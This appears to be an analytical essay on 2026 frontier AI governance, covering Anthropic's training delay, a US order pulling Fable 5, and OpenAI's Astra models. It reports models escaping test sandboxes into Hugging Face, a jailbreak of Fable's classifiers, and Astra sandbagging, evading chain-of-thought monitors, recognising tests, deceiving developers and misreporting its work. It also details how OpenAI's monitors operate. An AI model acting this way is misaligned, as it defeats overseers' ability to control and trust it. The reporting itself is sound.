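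In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagines that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if another lab does. If Anthropic would win the race half the time, competing raises the overall chance from 60% to 70%, so stopping alone looks like a mistake. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten points whoever wins, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. Amodei and Mowshowitz differ mainly over how much this hurry lowers the chance, which nobody has measured.

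### From the August risk report to the November threshold

Anthropic has revised the details of its policy four times since February, most recently in July 2026. In its August 2026 risk report, it concluded that it did not need to pause. Under the new rules, the company's own executives made this judgement. METR reviewed the report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its research.

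On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The February version of the policy attaches a list of measures to that threshold, none of which requires the company to stop training. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. It must also assess its models' alignment systematically, become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, publish its progress and let at least one independent expert review it.

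Under the old policy, the same finding would have been much harder for Anthropic to handle. According to Karnofsky, staff understood that a dramatic acceleration of AI research would require security against state-backed hackers, which Anthropic could not have achieved in time without something like a pause. The company might still have used its exception for when rivals were careless, but it would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. The February revision therefore made a practical difference within nine months. The rule for a clear leader did not apply either, if the leading labs are as close together as Amodei believes.

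Eight days later, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped promise to pause as evidence. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes signatories ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Signatories with such different aims can agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but still disagree about what it should do instead.

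Amodei's essay of 30 November can be read as a reply, though he may not have meant it as one. He wrote that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes, but that its record validated its strategy and that it had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought authoritarian states must not develop it first and the benefits were great. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The essay answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of inconsistency, because Amodei accepts that a company in Anthropic's position speeds up the race it warns about.

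### What the six-week delay was worth

Amodei's essay proposed legislation and explained the delay to pretraining, which will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the next model's weights before pretraining began. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

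Anthropic moved staff to alignment work and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though customers keep the existing ones. It will also try waiting 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" in research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

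The two-week wait is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its coding tools. The 24-hour check missed problems that appeared only in very long working sessions, and two weeks leaves time to run many such sessions. As Lotz describes it, however, the wait covers only capabilities research, so a model could still do damage in other internal work. The wait also slows the company little. If a new model makes researchers 10% faster than the old one, Anthropic loses a little over one day of work by waiting 14 days. The loss would be greater when a new model is a larger improvement over the last, which is also when a longer check is most useful.

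Estimates of the training delay's effect differ widely. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and if Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay could use up almost half of it. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about one-twentieth of the delay's length.

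Both can be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race and the forecasters are describing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, its existing models can still help with that research, and other labs do not have to wait. A lab can therefore fall well behind its competitors while barely delaying dangerous AI. This is close to what Kaplan said in February about stopping alone, and it makes the delay a poor substitute for an agreement among labs. But Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If the work succeeds, the six weeks could do a lot for that aim even without delaying dangerous AI.

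The delay probably hurt Anthropic less than it would have a few months earlier. Its closest rival, OpenAI, had also lost time, having delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. Investors did not object either, since the shares rose on the news. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. The six-week delay partly meets that test, but six weeks is short and it is unclear how much Anthropic gave up.

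Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it. Neither had access to Anthropic's training schedule. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, who would be better able to check.

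## Government control over releases in 2026

Anthropic decided for itself when to delay its next model and for how long, but it had no such choice in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign users of its two most advanced models, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

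In April, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners received Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. No official had to approve this limited release, which showed that a private company could build a powerful hacking tool and decide alone who received it.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Earlier in the year, it had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology. The two sides were still contesting the designation in two federal courts when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

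On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

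The order allows the government up to 30 days of early access before a model is released to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but the public may wait longer. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then gives trusted partners two weeks, the public gets the model 44 days after the government does. A leaked earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days.

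The order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon or had misbehaved inside the lab. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law and policy site Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing or new statute. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House had posted that it was not conducting AI model oversight, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. PPC Land nonetheless found the framework similar in structure to a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

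### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

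The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.

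Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still do the same work with another model after Fable was withdrawn. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and Amazon's researchers could check the results. The government has not published evidence of a greater danger.

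The dispute is partly about what a jailbreak proves. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look harmful. Anthropic had set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Amazon's technique got past the classifiers, but Anthropic said it unlocked only routine defensive work that had been blocked as a precaution. An official who sees a safeguard fail may reasonably worry about what else will get through. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring a model's withdrawal after any narrow one would halt all new releases.

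To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It measures how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's account, but probably high on ease of use, since it took little more than a request to fix some code. Someone would still have to decide which score justifies a recall.

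Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

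In addition to the classifier, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised them access to the safeguards, staff to help with the tests and a significant amount of computing power. Earlier access might not have prevented the clash, though. Anthropic had already worked with the American government and the UK AI Security Institute in the weeks before the launch, when testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and it still received an order three days after the launch.

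### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce relied on its power over exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one this broadly.

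The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the two provisions Commerce cited. The first covers exports for use by military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country and did not say which military use it feared. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a powerful AI model better, but Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

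Sending a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, to a customer abroad would probably be an export. Releasing them to a foreign national in the United States would probably count as one too, under a rule on "deemed exports". But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights. This is much like other cloud computing, which Commerce has treated as a service outside these rules. The department also explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

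Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of copying its models this way. If answers can reveal enough of the technology, access to the model starts to look like a release of the technology. But the export rules on software make this argument harder to make. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the original program.

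Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. Commerce did not use this theory, since its letter covered the models as a whole. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the law protects the free exchange of information. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. Anthropic complied throughout. A legally doubtful order can therefore keep a model off the market for longer than a company can wait for a court ruling.

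### The first release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy had requested the limit while the administration built its testing framework. Axios called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

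OpenAI released three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. In public, he called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. The company had already spent several weeks testing its safeguards with attacks and strengthening them, so it considered its testing finished.

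OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), whereas Anthropic had received an order. OpenAI also argued that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default. According to The Information, Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. That would be a sensible calculation for a company whose closest competitor had just lost its best product overnight.

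The limits lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted them. For about a week after 1 July, the government's limits kept most customers from buying GPT-5.6, while they could buy Fable 5.

### Licensing by another name

A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing, and said all tests and meetings with government experts are voluntary.

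The denial is legally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI would have faced no penalty under any published rule for refusing. It does not hold for Fable, because Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's models and then withdrew it in writing. Commerce did this under export law rather than the June order.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the two cases have to be read together, because once the government has shut down one developer's model, its request to the next developer works as a threat. In effect, officials then set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is that a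 president could abuse this power, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by holding up a company while letting through a rival in which his family had invested.

Critics with different politics reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes the June order as the start of mandatory approval before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that explanation somewhat, since OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract to work on classified systems.

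Unlike an ordinary licence, the informal system has no published conditions, deadline for the decision or way to appeal. Anthropic could therefore object to the order and still say that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

Fixed conditions would also ease the race between labs, as the minimum standard does in Qi's model. A developer cannot prepare for a standard it does not know, and an official who decides case by case may delay one company's release while allowing its rival's.

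Investors and executives complained about the same uncertainty and about the delay itself. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who called the new policy "hugely bearish" and thought investors would value labs less if the government could hold up their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said it is hard to build "when there's a moving target". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to restrictions more generally and warned against abandoning a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, attributed much of AI's rapid progress to labs constantly leapfrogging each other.

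Kedrosky's prediction has not held up well. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November, five months after the government switched off its best model, although they might have valued it higher without that risk. The complaint about moving targets is stronger, because it applies even if the government's decisions are good.

### What the government tests in secret

In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are also secret, although the NSA may share assessments with developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what makes a model covered, what happens if a developer disagrees, or whether officials treat all companies alike.

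The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. Publishing a set of hacking problems would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well on them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, told Axios that labs might game any benchmarks used for regulation. Neither concern is a reason to keep the procedure secret, because the government could publish who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions.

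### The White House Accord

The administration made a more public arrangement on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

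The companies made four commitments:

- They will maintain internal controls that track a model's abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, check its alignment and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team will manage these controls.
- An external auditor will verify that the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure that the company deals with the risks they identify.

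This covers more dangers than the June order, including models that misbehave inside a company. But Deutscher notes that the leading labs already had several of these measures, and that OpenAI had such controls when its model broke into Hugging Face. The outside audit could add something new if the auditor has enough access to find controls that don't work.

The Accord had no dates at first. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees it, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as chair. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,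 lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply a first set of minimum standards to the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. A lab could hire one on 30 December, release a new model in January and receive the first audit months later without missing a deadline. The last commitment is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

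Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary but "morally binding". The companies' public promises could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. Its head, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The Accord's greater advantage is that six competitors have the same deadlines, so none of them falls behind the others by hiring an auditor. But the Accord does not require any of them to delay a release if the auditor finds a problem.

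### What binding law requires before release

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. The US federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, and that some federal proposals would temporarily override state rules.

| | European Union | California | New York |
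|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty before release | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
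| Power to stop a release | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that today's leading models exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

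A company that signs the code of practice promises to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the European market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

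The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine developers that refuse. A company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue for four quarters would earn $68 billion and face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. Before August, the Commission relied more on developers' goodwill. It announced its agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos on 1 June, nearly two months after the model's limited release. A developer can still avoid the Commission's powers by keeping a model out of Europe and selling it everywhere else.

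California's SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must explain how they assess the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

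A developer can comply with these requirements and still release a dangerous model if it describes the risk honestly and follows its own framework. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might worry a large company more than the fine.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

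In the United States, the laws that set clear duties give the government no power to stop a release. But the government stopped one in June under a law that Congress wrote for exports. The European Commission has explicit power to stop a release, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

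## OpenAI's Astra models: paused, released, cancelled

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released two Astra models and cancelled another, all without any known government order. It acted under its own safety framework, which it began to rewrite in August.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stop running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
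| July to August | Pause RL training of the latest models for two weeks | Training needed better security and monitoring |
| 7 August | Pause any work on Astra that does not meet new security controls | Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability |
| Until 28 August | Hold back the largest planned RL run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
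| Late September | Halt training of the most powerful models | One had got around security controls to reach the internet |
| 28 September | Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | It did badly in alignment tests |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Constantin (2026) counts at least three such escapes in three weeks in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

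OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards because it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The company later concluded from further tests that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in, but those safeguards were off inside the lab, where the attack originated.

OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

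Soon after the break-in, OpenAI restored a restricted way for models to run code, then checked each kind of research separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

### The "Critical" rating

Astra, a newer model, had no part in the break-in. On 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models rated "High", the level below, and also during development for models rated "Critical", "irrespective of deployment plans". A "Critical" rating therefore also restricts OpenAI's own staff.

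OpenAI applied the stricter rules before it was sure. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Work that met the new controls could continue. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this was the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos Preview for the same reason in April, but OpenAI also held back development.

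By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

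One of the threshold's two conditions refers to attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems. The public evidence covers only a few, so OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it chose the stricter rating. The ExploitBench results also reflect the wider access OpenAI planned to give defenders, not the default settings of the public product.

### What stopped in August, and the price of monitoring

The two-week pause applied to RL training of models that OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. If so, it must have begun before the 7 August finding, in response to Hugging Face rather than to Astra's rating.

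OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. A significant amount of other research had to wait for OpenAI to move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

In the new monitoring system, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text that a model reads and writes. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can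 establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A fast attack could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the system still depends on the isolation of the test environment.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights) takes about 20% as much computing as the inference itself. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored inference took up 40% of a lab's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. Monitoring uses more computing as sales grow, because OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model works with tools. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing for research or lower its prices.

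### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning, arguing that its safeguards were now strong enough for a "Critical" model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters backed up the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

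Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these safeguards would also prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which weakens the case for release. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had mostly done this under instruction, and that the company had found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But if a model can hide its intentions when asked to, monitoring is a poor guarantee against one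 that hides them without being asked. Transformer also worried that Astra behaved well in OpenAI's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment findings, published on 28 September, add to that worry. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the Institute's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and put malicious code into open-source projects. Robert Kirk, who leads this testing at the Institute, found the attacks concerning even though the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, because its reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

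In OpenAI's own honeypot tests, Astra had never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI had based the honeypots on the Hugging Face incident and had also adapted Astra's safety training to its lessons. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour without becoming equally careful elsewhere. OpenAI's claim that Astra was its "most aligned model to date" therefore holds for its own tests but not for the Institute's.

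### The September halt and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, The Guardian reported on 27 September that the company had again halted training of its latest models. One of its most powerful models had got around security controls to reach the internet. The August rules were supposed to prevent a single failure from letting a model escape. If the model escaped after those rules took effect, either they failed or OpenAI had not yet applied them to that work.

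The next day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was cancelled because the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done during a task, and because it went beyond its assignments, using outside tools and services without asking permission (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance. Both faults are especially dangerous in such work because nobody checks each step.

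CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had promised in August to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour but had not published a pass mark. Neither Gangwar nor Jackson reports any test scores from Jain's interview, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed the standard narrowly or badly.

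The cancellation came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company might have announced the model. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the pretraining was not wasted. But the company lost some of the later training and went without a better flagship model for seven weeks.

### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so they did not cover the behavior that made GPT-6.1 Astra fail. The framework's rules for dangerous models under development also did not yet apply to the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not rated them "Critical".

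OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release, and to combine alignment, monitoring and security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still hypothetical. OpenAI did not say whether the new version would keep the 2025 clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival does.

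OpenAI had already introduced some of the new rules. One required it to monitor all RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a new model with a familiar one is easier than deciding whether it has crossed a danger threshold, and it makes the rule apply earlier. By September, models of Astra's class also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. Anthropic had a similar 24-hour check for Mythos Preview, but OpenAI did not give a minimum length for its evaluation.

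OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, follows the same plan from research to internal use and release. The company still used the levels "High" and "Critical" to rate GPT-6.2. It had added rules on behaviour but kept its capability thresholds.

### What changed between 6.1 and 6.2

OpenAI still used the number 6.1 for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 26 October, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for Terra, with results from tests of deception and the honeypots. On the same day, four weeks after the cancellation, it gave outside testers early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

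SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes its tests of the model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested the model with the external filters switched off to see what it would refuse by itself. An early version rarely refused to help evade screening, the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards of the public product had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

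The improvement over GPT-6.1 is harder to judge because the system card's main findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, especially agentic ones. If GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly worse than its predecessors, as Jain told the Journal, OpenAI seems to have restored the model to roughly its September standard.

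It did not fully solve the problem of deception. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This is a milder form of what Jain had described, but a user who reads such a report may believe a task is finished when it isn't. Early versions were also easier to jailbreak, which OpenAI partly corrected by making the models refuse more high-risk requests.

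The alignment scores are also less trustworthy than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a more capable model needs to be better aligned and can more easily appear aligned. Under the heading "Misaligned!", he discusses the UK AI Security Institute's own alignment results for GPT-6.2.

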